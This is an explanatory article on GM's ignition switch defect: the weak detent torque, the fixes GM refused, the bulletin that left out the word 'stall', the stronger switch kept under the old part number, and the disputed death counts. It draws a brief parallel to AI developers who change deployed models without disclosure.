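# Quiet design changes without disclosure: the GM ignition switch case and unannounced changes to AI models

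## What was wrong with the ignition switch?

Between 2002 and late 2006, General Motors (GM) built small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or the pull of a heavy key ring could move the key out of its driving position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags could fail to inflate in a crash. GM recalled the cars in February 2014, and a compensation fund it paid for later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

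The case is also a well-documented example of a quiet change, in which a manufacturer corrects a known problem in a product without telling users or the regulator that it did so or why. In April 2006, a GM engineer approved a stronger switch under the old part number, and GM left the cars already on the road as they were. GM has admitted changing the switch and keeping the part number, but whether anyone meant to hide the defect is still disputed. Developers of AI models can face a similar choice when they find unsafe behaviour in a model that people already use, since they can alter or replace it without saying why.

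### How the switch held the key

An ignition switch converts the key's position into electrical commands. The engine and airbags have power when the key is in Run. If it moves to Accessory, the engine shuts off and the airbags may not deploy. GM began work on the switch in this case in 1997 and meant to use it in several car lines, according to *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014), a summary of GM's internal investigation in the trade magazine Electronic Design. GM expected it to be cheaper and more reliable than the switches it replaced. The company also wanted the key to turn lightly, according to *GM redesigned ignition switch to give small cars European feel* (2014), an Associated Press article in the Toledo Blade.

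The switch contains a small spring-loaded pin, called the detent plunger, that presses against a plate with notches called detents. When the key reaches Run, the spring pushes the plunger into a notch, which holds the key there until something turns it hard enough to force the plunger out. If the plunger is short or the spring is weak, the key turns out of Run with little force.

Engineers express the effort as torque, or turning force, in newton-centimetres (N·cm). One N·cm is the torque produced by a force of one newton, about the weight of a 100-gram object, acting one centimetre from the axis. GM specified 20 N·cm, plus or minus 5, for turning the switch from Run to Accessory, so a switch that turned at less than 15 N·cm failed the specification. Engineers working for people who were suing GM measured 9.24 N·cm in the switch of a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt, a little over 60 percent of the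 minimum. The figure appears in a set of slides, McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014).

When the key slipped into Accessory, the engine stopped, and the steering and brakes lost their power assistance. The driver could still steer and brake, and could restart the engine after shifting into neutral or park. GM relied on those facts in 2005 when it decided that advice to dealers was a sufficient response, according to its later letter to the regulator, *NHTSA Recall No. 14V-047* (2014).

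That reasoning left out the airbags. The module that controls them runs a program that detects crashes, and the program shuts down after the key leaves Run. The airbags can still inflate if the crash happens before the key moves, but they may not if it happens afterward. GM's engineers described the typical sequence in *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch*, a slide deck for the executives who decided on the recall. A car runs off the road or hits something small, and the jolt or the driver's knee turns the key. The serious impact follows a moment later, when the airbags are already off. In every report the engineers had collected of a crash in which an airbag should have inflated and did not, the car had left the road surface.

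The switch's low torque turned an ordinary knock into a stall. A key close to the knee is easier to knock, but GM's own comparison counts against the key's position as the main cause. For a large male driver, the engineers measured 91 mm between the Cobalt's key cylinder and the leg, more than in ten other GM models. In the Chevrolet Malibu, the gap was 56 mm. Short drivers sit differently, though, and GM told dealers that they were more likely to have the problem.

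### The approval of 2002

GM knew about the low torque before it sold any cars with the switch. Eaton supplied the switch until 2001, when Delphi took over Eaton's business. Raymond DeGiorgio, GM's design release engineer for the switch, was responsible for its specification and for approving changes to it. He completed the specification in March 2001, although Eaton's representatives had already told GM that the switch was not reaching the torque GM had asked for.

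GM admitted much of the following in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). In 2001 and early 2002, tests of an early version by the supplier, Delphi, repeatedly came back "Not OK". A July 2001 GM report on the Saturn Ion, the first car due to get the switch, noted "low detent plunger force". General Motors told the regulator in 2014 that a report, apparently the same one, also recorded that a design change had solved the problem. But every set of samples still fell below specification in Delphi's validation tests in January 2002, as Fortune (2014) reported from the internal investigation.

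In February a Delphi engineer told DeGiorgio that the torque was as low as 9.5 N·cm. The engineer also warned that a fix could crack the switch's rotors, wear out the detent early and compromise the electrical functions. DeGiorgio did not want to risk the electrical performance or delay production, and told Delphi to "maintain present course", though there was "still too soft of a detent". He described himself as "tired of the switch from hell". The switch went into the Ion, which reached buyers that year. On 28 March 2002 DeGiorgio recommended it for the Cobalt as well.

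So the approval was a knowing departure from the specification, but it is much less clear that anyone thought it would make the car less safe. In the admitted account, the two engineers weighed torque against electrical reliability, cost and schedule, with no mention of airbags. According to Fortune's summary of the internal investigation, DeGiorgio told nobody else that the part was substandard. GM engineers who investigated the stalls over the following decade did not know that the switch had never met its specification.

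### A key ring in a pothole

GM's engineers calculated for the recall committee how much the torque shortfall mattered on the road, and they set out the steps in their slides.

Torque is force multiplied by distance from the axis. A key ring hangs slightly to one side of the lock's axis, and GM's figures imply a distance of between 1.1 and 1.25 cm, depending on the tilt of the steering column. In a stationary car, a key ring must weigh 1.80 to 2.08 lb (0.8 to 0.9 kg) to turn a switch that gives way at 10 N·cm. The weight rises to 2.70 to 3.12 lb at the minimum specification of 15 N·cm, and to 3.59 to 4.16 lb at the target of 20 N·cm. Hardly anyone carries two pounds of keys, so by these figures even the weak switch looks safe.

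A moving car is another matter. The engineers weighed a plausible set of keys: a remote fob of 20 g and three keys of 15, 12 and 45 g, or 92 g (0.20 lb) altogether. At rest that is about a tenth of what the weak switch needs. But in a test over a severe pothole at 25 mph, GM had recorded a peak vertical acceleration of 13.1 times gravity. For that instant the keys pull like a much heavier ring:

0.2028 lb × 13.1 = 2.66 lb

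This is well over the 2.08 lb that is enough to turn a 10 N·cm switch in any column position, so the weak switch moves. It is 0.04 lb less than the 2.70 lb needed to turn a switch that just meets the minimum specification with the column at its highest, so that switch holds.

The estimate is rough because GM measured the jolt in a different car, a Cadillac ATS, and at the airbag module rather than at the key. The estimate also treats a momentary peak as a steady weight and leaves out the driver's knee. The pothole was the worst of ten tests. In the next worst, at 30 mph, the jolt reached 7.25 times gravity. At that level the same keys would pull with only 1.47 lb of force, too little to turn even the weak switch, but one or two more keys, for a total of 113 to 130 g, would have been enough.

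The same calculation supports the advice to drivers to remove extra items from their key rings. In the big pothole, a fob and a single 15 g key pull with a force of 1.01 lb, which the weak switch can withstand.

### Bulletins, recalls and the cars affected

Complaints began soon after the Ion went on sale. In June 2003, the owner of an Ion with 3,474 miles reported having "bumped the key and the car shut off". Representative Diana DeGette read out that claim at a congressional hearing in April 2014 and said that GM had received more than 130 like it in the decade after it was made (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2015).

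GM first responded in February 2005 with a notice to dealers, but not owners, that named low torque as the cause. Valukas (2014), the lawyer who led the internal investigation, describes this notice in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*. In December 2005 GM issued a service bulletin, a manufacturer's notice to dealers on how to handle a complaint. In it, GM told dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains. GM also offered an insert that turned the slot in the key's head into a small hole, so that the ring could no longer slide to one side and pull with more leverage. According to GM's warranty records, dealers gave the insert to 474 customers.

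In a safety recall, unlike a service bulletin, the manufacturer formally reports a safety defect to the regulator, which in the United States is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), then notifies owners and provides a free remedy. Dealers also depend on part numbers, the codes that a manufacturer, its suppliers and its dealers use to identify a component. When GM modified this same switch to fix an early fault that kept Ions from starting in the cold, the modified switch got a new part number.

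GM issued the recall in two steps in February 2014. On 7 February it reported the Cobalt and the Pontiac G5, a total of 619,122 cars according to NHTSA's *Special Order* (2014). On 25 February it added four more models with the same switch, another 748,024 cars.

| Model | Model years | Cars in the first US recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Cobalt and Pontiac G5 | 2005–2007 (G5: 2007) | 619,122 |
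| Saturn Ion | 2003–2007 | 478,834 |
| Chevrolet HHR | 2006–2007 | 213,583 |
| Pontiac Solstice | 2006–2007 | 40,060 |
| Saturn Sky | 2007 | 15,547 |

GM later extended the recall to model years 2008 to 2011. It told dealers in *Bulletin No.: 14092* (2014) that repair shops might have fitted old switches to those newer cars as spare parts. Fortune (2015) reported that the recall covered about 2.6 million cars worldwide.

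GM finalized the torque specification in March 2001, and DeGiorgio approved the weak switch in February 2002. The Ion went on sale that year and the Cobalt in 2004. Dealers received their first notice in February 2005. DeGiorgio approved the stronger switch in April 2006, but GM's investigators didn't learn of it until 2013. The recall began in February 2014.

### Why the death counts differ

Three figures for the deaths are in circulation: 13, 15 and 124. They differ mainly because GM and the compensation fund counted different things.

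In 2014, GM put the number of deaths at 13, counting only people who died in frontal crashes in which a front airbag did not inflate, possibly because of the switch. CNNMoney (2014) described an October 2006 crash in Wisconsin in which a Cobalt hit a tree and two teenage passengers died. Under that rule, GM counted Amy Rademaker, who sat in front, but not Natasha Weigel, who sat in the back, where the car had no airbags.

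GM also left out Brooke Melton, who died in 2010 after the switch in her Cobalt turned off and the car skidded on a wet road into a side-impact crash. "They're playing with numbers," her mother, Beth Melton, said in CNNMoney's *GM* (2014). The families argued that a sudden stall can cause a crash whether or not the airbags then deploy. That is a fair objection to using 13 as the toll for the whole defect, because GM's rule covered only one of the two ways the switch could kill.

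GM defended the number as an engineering judgement. It told NBC Washington that it had assessed the claims data available to it and had no information on most of the fatal crashes involving the recalled cars. The 13 were therefore cases GM had been able to examine, and it may have missed others. The evidence was mixed even in the cases it had. Of 23 alleged non-deployments in the 2005 to 2007 Cobalts and their sister models, the cars' data recorders showed the key in Accessory in 13, Run in eight and Off in one, and the remaining recorder held no data. By September 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, still using the test of whether the switch might have contributed to a frontal airbag's failure to inflate.

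The figure of 124 deaths comes from the compensation fund, which GM hired the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg to run. His rules were broader, Fortune (2014) reported. Drivers, passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars could all claim, even if the driver had been speeding, drinking or using a phone, but not if the airbag had inflated. The fund approved 124 of the 473 death claims it received, according to Just Auto. It also approved 275 injury claims and paid $594.5 million in all, including at least $1 million for each approved death claim, CNNMoney (2015) reported.

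Autoblog (2015) noted that the fund made no technical evaluation of the crashes, so its total counts claims that met a rule for payment. Some of the 124 people might have died even with a sound switch. The total may also omit deaths that the switch caused, because the fund could count only people whose families applied, and it rejected any crash in which an airbag had inflated, even if a stall had caused the crash. GM said in September 2014, when the fund's tally stood at 21, that it would accept Feinberg's determinations as the final number, according to Fortune (2014).

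## What did GM change in 2006, and what did it leave unsaid?

Before DeGiorgio approved the stronger switch in April 2006, GM considered several ways to stop the key from slipping and rejected them all. By then its engineers had decided that the fault was an inconvenience rather than a danger.

### The fixes GM refused

In October 2004 Gary Altman, the engineering manager for the Cobalt and the Ion, tested some of the first Cobalts off the line. Beech, Lienert and Cowan (2014) reported for Reuters, in *Documents Show GM's Early Knowledge Of Switch Defect*, that he noted the driver's knee had bumped the key and turned off the ignition. GM opened an engineering inquiry in November, the first of six over the next five years. That same month, engineers in GM's high-performance group told DeGiorgio that Cobalts had stalled on the test track, and one asked whether the switch met its specification.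 DeGiorgio did not answer directly, according to Electronic Design. In a chronology it drew up years later, GM listed an October 2004 report that the key took little effort to turn. Engineers had closed the report because the "part met requirements", although it did not.

General Motors' *GMX001 Lock Module Detent in RUN* (2014), a slide deck that Congress later published, sets out the engineers' options. The supplier preferred to add a detent to the lock that the key fits into, so that the lock would help the switch hold the key. This would have cost 57 cents a car plus $179,143 for tooling, and taken about a year. A plastic sleeve in the lock would have cost 28 cents a car plus $152,145 for tooling, but the lock housing had too little material to trim, and two suppliers would have had to adjust their parts to each other. The engineers also considered changing the slot in the key but ruled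 it out because the ring on the remote fob would still give the keys some leverage.

According to Valukas, neither of the two "Best Solutions" shown to a review committee on 1 March 2005 would have improved the switch. Someone at an early 2005 meeting had advised against any fix because the switch was "very fragile", according to The Hill's *Congressional probe finds GM failed to install fixes to defect twice*. Delphi had given DeGiorgio a similar warning in 2002.

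GM closed the inquiry in March 2005. An engineer, Blendi Sullaj, wrote in the file that "none of the solutions represents an acceptable business case." GM later admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice that its engineers had thought each remedy too slow, too expensive and incomplete. They could weigh the fixes this way because they had already decided that the fault did not threaten safety. The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager disagreed. He thought a sudden loss of power steering and power brakes might be dangerous and that GM should fix the fault whatever the cost, though he was not thinking of the airbags either.

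The 57 cents became the best-known number in the case after Representative DeGette cited it at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing in April 2014. It was the price of the extra detent in the lock, not of a better switch, and it excluded tooling. Spreading the tooling cost over the 248,137 Cobalts and G5s of model year 2007 in the United States adds 72 cents, for a total of about $1.29 a car. GM's engineers estimated that recalling 778,563 cars in North America would cost $41.3 million, or about $53 a car. This comparison makes the fix GM refused look a little better than it was, since a new lock in 2006 would not have helped the Cobalts GM had already sold.

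A manager opened a second inquiry in May 2005, noting that GM was having to buy back Cobalts because of the fault. This time the engineers at first agreed to give the 2007 Cobalt a key with a small hole instead of a slot, but then dropped the idea. GM has since admitted that the new key head would have significantly reduced the shutoffs for less than a dollar a car. That is a more favorable assessment than the one in the slides, but the two are compatible because a hole shortens the lever without removing it.

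In September 2005 GM's engineers discussed a third possibility, an entirely new switch for the Cobalt and the Ion, which shared the Delta platform, and for their sister models. It would have cost an extra 90 cents a car and $400,000 in tooling, and they considered delaying it until fall 2008. Lori Queen, the executive in charge of small cars, objected: "I'm not sure it's ok to wait." An email chain of 30 September had the subject line "No new Delta/Kappa ign switch for MY 08" (model year 2008), according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Document Binder Index* (2014).

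### What GM told drivers, dealers and NHTSA

Drivers could have read about the stalls in 2005. Journalists testing the new Cobalt had switched off the engine by accident, and in June two GM executives in charge of safety test-drove one and found that a knee could easily do the same. GM then issued a press statement conceding that "in rare cases when a combination of factors is present" a driver could cut the engine by bumping the key. It advised people to take nonessential items off their key rings. When the press asked further, GM said it did not believe that this was a safety concern, and the Cleveland Plain Dealer called it "pretty funny to hear somebody pretend" that it wasn't.

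GM's product investigations group, which dealt with faults in cars already on the road, opened an investigation on 23 June and closed it on 28 June. The people who reviewed the problem that summer decided it was not a safety issue and did not need to be considered further for a recall. None of them seems to have realised that the airbags lost power along with the engine, although some GM employees had understood the connection by 2001.

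GM then wrote to its dealers. Its February 2005 notice had "Engine Stalls" in the title, and an early draft of the December service bulletin also used the word, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). The final version referred instead to the "potential for the driver to inadvertently turn off the ignition", so a dealer who searched GM's bulletins for "stall" would not have found the December bulletin.

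GM has admitted that it deliberately left the word "stall" out of the bulletin. The senior manager of the investigations group, who controlled the wording of bulletins, ordered the omission to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, though he knew that customers would naturally say "stalling". Valukas explained that "stall" was a "hot" word at GM because it might suggest that the car needed a recall rather than a bulletin. The company had been trying to persuade NHTSA that a stall was not always a safety defect. NHTSA agreed with the general point but had also indicated that manufacturers might still have to recall cars that stalled.

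GM sent the bulletin to NHTSA as well as to dealers, CNNMoney reported, so the regulator did receive a description of the fault, though without the word most likely to prompt a closer look. The admission concerns only one manager and one document. It doesn't explain why DeGiorgio, an engineer in a different part of the company, kept the old part number the following spring, and his motive is still disputed.

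The bulletin reached few drivers because dealers offered the key insert only to customers who complained. GM's agreement with the Justice Department says about 430 customers had received one by 2014, while its warranty records show 474 and DeGette said more than 500. Each count works out to roughly one insert for every 3,000 cars in the first US recalls.

### A longer plunger under an old number

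In late 2005, after plans for the new switch had stalled, DeGiorgio began discussing a smaller change with Delphi. He had received many complaints about the switch from other GM employees. He was also still trying to fix the fault that kept some cars from starting in the cold, and both repairs went into the same revised switch.

The revision had three new parts. A new printed circuit board addressed the starting fault. A taller detent plunger and a spring with more coils increased the torque needed to turn the key, because fitting them in the same housing compressed the spring more tightly.

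Before a supplier's part goes into production cars, it has to pass what GM calls the production part approval process. The revised switch passed in the last week of April 2006. GM's engineers gave the date as 26 April in most of their slides and 24 April in one. The sign-off form listed among the House committee's exhibits is dated 25 April.

DeGiorgio then told Delphi to keep the old part number, so nobody could tell an old switch from a new one without taking it apart. GM has admitted that keeping the number went against its accepted practice. Delphi recorded the decision in an internal memo of 27 May 2006, according to Beech and colleagues.

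Nobody has established when the stronger switch reached the assembly line. Electronic Design puts the start of production some time after 26 June 2006. In one set of slides, General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment*, the engineers called the breakpoint, meaning the date or vehicle from which a changed part is fitted, "unknown" in one place and "possibly Oct '06" in another. In a later version they believed it was early November 2006, but still marked it as unconfirmed. GM kept building cars with the weak switch for at least two months after approving the stronger one, and perhaps for six.

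The engineers used this guess when they estimated the cost of a recall. In one estimate, they assumed key inserts for every car but new switches only for cars built before 1 November 2006. If GM actually began installing the new switch after that date, some owners would have received an insert but kept a weak switch.

GM did nothing in 2006 for the cars it had already sold. It did not tell their owners that a stronger switch existed or report the change to NHTSA as the remedy for a defect. In October, within weeks of when it later guessed the new switch had arrived, it updated the service bulletin to cover the 2007 models. GM still advised lightening the key ring and fitting an insert. It sold more than 200,000 of the cars each year from 2005 to 2007, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

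### What the new switch cost

Accounts differ on how much the 2006 change cost. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) put the cost at less than a dollar a switch plus $400,000 in tooling, and said GM had rejected the same changes in 2005 for lack of a business case. Fortune, summarising the internal investigation, reported that the change cost nothing and used a part that had been available since 2001.

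Fortune's version is more likely. The $400,000 matches the cost of the new switch that GM's engineers discussed postponing in September 2005, and Reuters, working from the released documents, treated DeGiorgio's change as a separate, smaller project. The Truth About Cars seems to have mistaken the cost of the new switch for the cost of DeGiorgio's change.

| Proposal | Added cost per car | Tooling | Outcome |
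|---|---|---|---|
| Extra detent in the lock | $0.57 | $179,143 | Refused, March 2005 |
| Plastic sleeve in the lock | $0.28 | $152,145 | Refused, March 2005 |
| Key with a hole instead of a slot | Under $1 | Not given | Refused in 2005, adopted in 2009 |
| Entirely new switch | $0.90 | $400,000 | Engineers discussed delay to fall 2008 |
| Longer plunger and stronger spring | None | None | Approved, April 2006 |

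If the change was free, cost cannot explain why GM started selling the Ion and the Cobalt without it. In 2002, DeGiorgio said he was worried about electrical performance and delay. By 2006, he had evidently found a way to avoid those problems or stopped worrying about them.

### What GM had on file

GM did not announce the change, but it has since admitted that it documented the change internally and that other engineers knew about it both at the time and later. In March 2007, for example, someone working on a different problem with the Ion logged a note that "the detent plunger torque force was increased" by DeGiorgio in April 2006. That note was in GM's records more than six years before its investigators learned of the change. Fortune's account, that DeGiorgio approached Delphi without anyone else at GM knowing and that no paperwork accompanied the change, is therefore too strong.

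Investigators should have been able to find the change in GM's usual records. Godown (2014), GM's vice president for government relations, told Congress in *GM's Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* that GM had to approve any change affecting a part's fit, form or function. Engineers normally tracked such changes as work orders in a database that investigators could search during the Cobalt investigation.

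That only helps if the work order is complete. According to GM Authority, a news site about the company, the order for the revised switch described the electrical change for cold starts but not the new spring and plunger. If so, an investigator who looked up the switch would have found a change that seemed unrelated to torque. This would also reconcile the conflicting accounts, because the revised switch had paperwork, but the work order left out the change that mattered for safety. GM Authority's report is weaker evidence than the admitted facts, so this explanation is tentative.

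The approval process may also have required little review by GM. The House committee understood Delphi to be a "self-certified" supplier. Godown did not confirm this, but explained that such a supplier could give a part final approval without another GM signature. DeGiorgio later denied knowing of the change.

### Whether the new switch met the specification

GM's minimum torque for turning the switch was 15 N·cm. According to Gardner Web's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*, Delphi told the House committee that most of the original switches it had tested turned at less than 10 N·cm, and most of the redesigned ones at 15 or less. At the hearing, DeGette said GM had approved the new switch knowing it fell below the minimum.

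In the facts GM admitted to the Justice Department, by contrast, the replacement switch is "non-defective" and the torque in later cars is "within specification". The evidence comes from a salvage yard, where GM's investigators examined 44 cars in May 2012 and measured the torque in most of them. The readings were higher, and met the minimum, from some point in model year 2007. The engineers calculated that average torque was between 0.9 and 10.7 N·cm higher in the later cars. The torque had therefore improved, but the sample was too small to show precisely how much.

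The two sets of figures may be closer than they look. "15 or less" includes switches that turned at exactly 15 and so just passed. GM's investigators also measured the torque needed to turn the key in the car, which includes friction in the lock of about 2 N·cm, according to GM's slides. A switch that gave way at 14 N·cm on a test bench could therefore measure 16 in a car. This explanation is possible but not established. If it is right, many of the new switches were close to the minimum and some were slightly below it.

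DeGette's claim about what GM knew is harder to support. The committee's exhibits include a Delphi memo on the switch's torque, but it is dated 15 May 2006, almost three weeks after the sign-off. By itself, the memo can't show that anyone at GM had seen poor results before approving the part.

A shortfall of one or two N·cm could still matter on the road. In the engineers' worst pothole, the 92 g set of keys pulled with a force of 2.66 lb. By the same figures, a switch needs between 12.8 and 14.8 N·cm to withstand that pull, depending on the tilt of the steering column, so a new switch that turned at 14 would have held with the column low but slipped with it high.

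The accident and complaint records suggest that the later cars were much safer, but they do not prove that the switch was the reason. For the Cobalt and its sister models, GM counted 19.6 reports of possible key movement per 100,000 cars a year for model year 2005, 7.4 for 2006 and 1.3 for 2007. The first drop came before the switch changed, and GM's engineers knew of no other change that would explain it. Of the five 2007 cars whose airbags allegedly did not deploy, four were built after the supposed breakpoint. Either the breakpoint was later than GM believed, or some of those airbags failed for another reason.

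For model years 2008 to 2010, the engineers did not blame the switch for any crash in which the airbags failed to deploy. They excluded one crash of a 2008 car because a faulty front sensor had already disabled its airbags. But in a letter to GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, the House committee suggested a possible link between the newer switch and 14 further deaths, Gardner Web reported.

### The key, at last

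In August 2009, GM replaced the slot in the key head with a hole, a change its engineers had agreed to and then dropped four years earlier. The new key came with the 2010 Cobalt. One engineer involved in the decision wrote that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea and stood on two feet". Anyone who compared the old and new keys could see the difference, which was not true of the switches. But owners of the older cars still had to complain to a dealer to get an insert that had the same effect.

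## Why does an unchanged part number matter?

The old and new switches looked alike from the outside, and GM sold both as part 10392423. Dealers, repair shops, parts wholesalers and GM's investigators relied on part numbers, so they had no ready way to tell the weak switch from the stronger one.

### Numbers and revisions

A part usually takes its number from its engineering drawing. A switch has one drawing for the whole assembly and others for the pieces inside it, such as the plunger and the spring, each with its own number. Dealers order the switch by the assembly's number, and the carmaker uses the same number in its parts list for each car.

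Engineers often change drawings, and they track the changes by giving each drawing a revision level, a letter or number that goes up with every change. Dealers seldom see the revision level. A dealer orders a switch by part number and receives whichever revision is in stock.

A changed part usually needs a new part number if the change alters its form, fit or function, meaning its shape, the way it joins the parts around it, or what it does. A contributor to *GM admits internal cover-up of fatal ignition switch problem*, a discussion on the Car Talk website, explained that the new number lets people distinguish the part from its earlier version. The contributor wrote that engineers at least change the "dash number", a suffix to the part number, and that GM should have changed one or the other for this switch.

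The rule is based on the idea that two parts with the same number should be interchangeable. GM's two switches were interchangeable in only one direction. A mechanic could improve an old car by installing the new switch, but installing an old switch in a new car brought the fault back.

The pieces inside the switch did have distinct markings. In their slides, General Motors engineers listed the new circuit board as revision 5 and gave the new plunger a separate number. Anyone with the drawings of those pieces could have seen the changes, which the part number of the complete switch did not show.

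### Was a stronger spring worth a new number?

Some people in the industry thought GM had done nothing unusual. *GM's ignition switch saga*, a column in the trade magazine Auto Service World, argued that suppliers often make "running changes" to a part during production and commonly track them by drawing revision, and that a new part number for every revision would throw the supply chain into chaos. The column accepted that a significant change in form, fit or function needs a new number, but said a slightly stronger spring did not qualify, because GM regarded the fault as an inconvenience at the time. Another contributor to the Car Talk discussion argued that a longer plunger of the same general appearance would normally need only a revision to its own drawing.

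At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July 2014, Delphi's chief executive, Rodney O'Neal, gave figures that support this view. Delphi had handled about 120,000 engineering changes in 2013, and only about 40 percent of them came with a new part number, leaving some 72,000 under old numbers (*Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2015). O'Neal called this "quite normal", said that other carmakers did the same, and pointed out that the carmaker, not the supplier, controls the number. The trade journalist Amend (2014), in *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist*, thought the testimony could prompt an industry-wide review.

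O'Neal's figures are a good reason not to treat an unchanged part number as proof that someone meant to hide a defect. They are a weaker defense of this decision, because he did not say what the 72,000 changes were. Many may have been drawing corrections or material substitutions that no driver would notice.

The 2006 change was meant to make the key noticeably harder to turn. GM's later measurements suggest that it added roughly 6 N·cm to a switch that had typically turned at less than 10 N·cm, which is more than a slight increase in spring tension. The rule applies whether GM saw the fault as a danger or an inconvenience, because how easily a switch turns is part of its function. GM had also given this switch a new part number after the earlier cold-start repair.

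Even if the new switch only restored GM's original specification, keeping the part number would have been safe only if GM had also removed the weak switches from cars and from dealers' shelves, and it did neither in 2006. The original specification is still a better argument for keeping the number. GM had specified a torque of 15 to 25 N·cm from the start, so on paper the new switch only did what the old one should have done. But Delphi's O'Neal told the senators that by approving the weak switch in 2002, GM had made its low torque the final specification. If so, the stronger switch departed from the specification and its function had changed.

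GM has not defended keeping the old part number. Doing so violated company protocol, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain* (Amend, 2014) reports that Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said it was "not an acceptable process" and never had been. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in the Car Talk discussion, Pat Donahue, an engineer who had worked at GM for almost two decades, called a new number "pretty much standard procedure" for a change like this one.

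GM has since paired its engineers with specifications analysts, who check that every change to a part is accurately recorded. In June 2014, Mark Reuss, then GM's head of product development, told reporters about the new check. He also said that the internal investigation had not examined other part-number changes and that GM could not rule out the same thing having happened with other parts.

### Comparing one model year with another

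When cars from one model year fail more often than cars from the next, investigators look for a part that changed between the two. They start with the lists of part numbers, so they are unlikely to suspect a part whose number stayed the same. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that the unchanged part number on GM's ignition switch caused "years of confusion among investigators", who could not see why the accident data differed so much between model years if the switch was the same in all of them.

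GM's engineers continued to assume that the same part number meant the same switch. In one set of slides, they wrote that the Cobalt, the Ion and their sister models "use same ignition switch part number" in all model years. In a later set, they wrote instead that the cars "have the same mechanical properties for the ignition switch". Delphi had already confirmed the longer plunger and stronger spring, and the engineers reported that change elsewhere in the later slides.

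The difference between model years was large. The engineers at General Motors counted every report that might involve a key slipping out of Run in a Cobalt, a G5 or the Canadian Pontiac Pursuit. They then divided by the number of cars and the years those cars had been on the road. For model year 2005 there were 248 reports, 140,646 cars and about nine years:

248 ÷ 140,646 × 100,000 ÷ 9 = 19.6 reports per 100,000 cars a year

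| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag non-deployments | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Owners' complaints to NHTSA of stalling | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Other complaints in GM's records | 56 | 43 | 10 |
| Key inserts fitted by dealers | 169 | 71 | 6 |
| Total | 248 | 134 | 22 |
| Reports per 100,000 cars a year | 19.6 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| The same, without key inserts | 6.2 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

The last row is calculated from GM's figures. It matters because most of the 2005 reports were for key inserts that dealers fitted under the service bulletin. The number of inserts depended on the switch, but also on whether drivers complained and whether dealers knew of the bulletin. Without the inserts, the rate still falls by a factor of between six and seven, which is too much to dismiss as a quirk of record-keeping.

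The new switch cannot explain the drop between 2005 and 2006, because that drop came before the switch went into the cars. The engineers said it happened "without any known changes".

GM needed more switches when it began building the Cobalt, so the supplier had to expand its tooling. Because the switches kept the same part number, the engineers also could not tell which mold cavities had produced the switches for which cars. If some cavities made slightly better switches than others, that might account for some of the first drop, but there is no evidence that they did.

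### Forty-four cars in a salvage yard

Because the part number had not changed, GM's engineers could not use it to tell the switches apart and had to measure them. On 22 May 2012, in a salvage yard, they used a torque tool to measure the effort needed to turn the key from Run to Accessory in 44 cars. The cars were 18 Cobalts, 13 Ions, 11 Chevrolet HHRs and two G5s from model years 2003 to 2010.

Five of the cars had received replacement switches, so the engineers later left those cars out and compared only original switches. They could not be sure they had found all the replacements, because some owners might have paid for a new switch outside the warranty.

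They then split the sample at November 2006, when they believed the new switch had reached the assembly line, and compared the average torque before and after. They used a t-test, a standard way to check whether the difference between two averages is larger than chance would readily produce, and concluded with 99 percent confidence that the two groups were distinct. Their range for the increase in average torque was 0.9 to 10.7 N·cm, with a midpoint of about 5.8 N·cm. The whole range is above zero, so the switches had almost certainly changed. But the range is wide, running from an increase a driver would barely notice to one that would double the torque of a weak switch.

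The test depended on splitting the cars at roughly the right date. GM's engineers presented the result after Delphi had confirmed the change to them, when they knew what to look for. If the new switch had carried its own part number, they could have sorted the 44 cars by reading it.

### The 2007 cars that do not fit

The alleged airbag failures fit poorly with a switch change in November 2006, since GM built four of the five 2007 cars involved after that date. The engineers had noted in earlier slides that the incidents were spread across the 2007 production months. They also knew of no difference between the late 2007 cars and the 2008 to 2010 cars, for which they counted no such failures. Stalling complaints fell steeply between model years 2006 and 2007, but airbag non-deployments fell only from 0.38 to 0.29 per 100,000 cars a year.

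GM may have kept fitting old switches for some time after November, but the other reports suggest a limit on how many. Suppose that old switches in the 2007 cars drew reports at the same rate as those in the 2006 cars, and that new switches drew none. If we also leave out the key inserts, old switches in about a quarter of the 2007 cars would be enough to account for every report. If GM had kept installing them for most of the model year, there should have been more reports. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 16 reports.

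Some of the airbags may also have failed for reasons unrelated to the switch, since the data recorders showed the key still in Run in eight of the 23 cars. GM's figures include only five cases from 2007, so the pattern could be chance.

Mixing old and new parts can hide a real difference, as an invented example shows. Imagine that old switches cause 20 reports per 100,000 cars a year and new ones cause 1. If a fifth of the later cars have old switches, the rate for the later cars is:

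0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8

An investigator who compares the earlier cars with the later ones finds rates of 20 and 4.8. That is only about a fourfold difference, although the switches themselves differ twentyfold, and the smaller difference is easier to attribute to something else, such as the drivers' ages or road conditions.

### Old switches among the spare parts

Old and new switches were also mixed outside the factory. Dealers kept switches for repairs, and Autoblog (2014) pointed out that they would have had trouble telling old switches from new ones because the part number had not changed. GM's engineers could not help because they did not know when the new switches had first gone out as spare parts.

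One contributor to the Car Talk discussion disagreed, arguing that anyone could tell the two apart by putting in a key and turning it. That might work for a mechanic with both kinds to compare, but it would be less reliable for a single spare switch, particularly one of the new ones that barely reached 15 N·cm.

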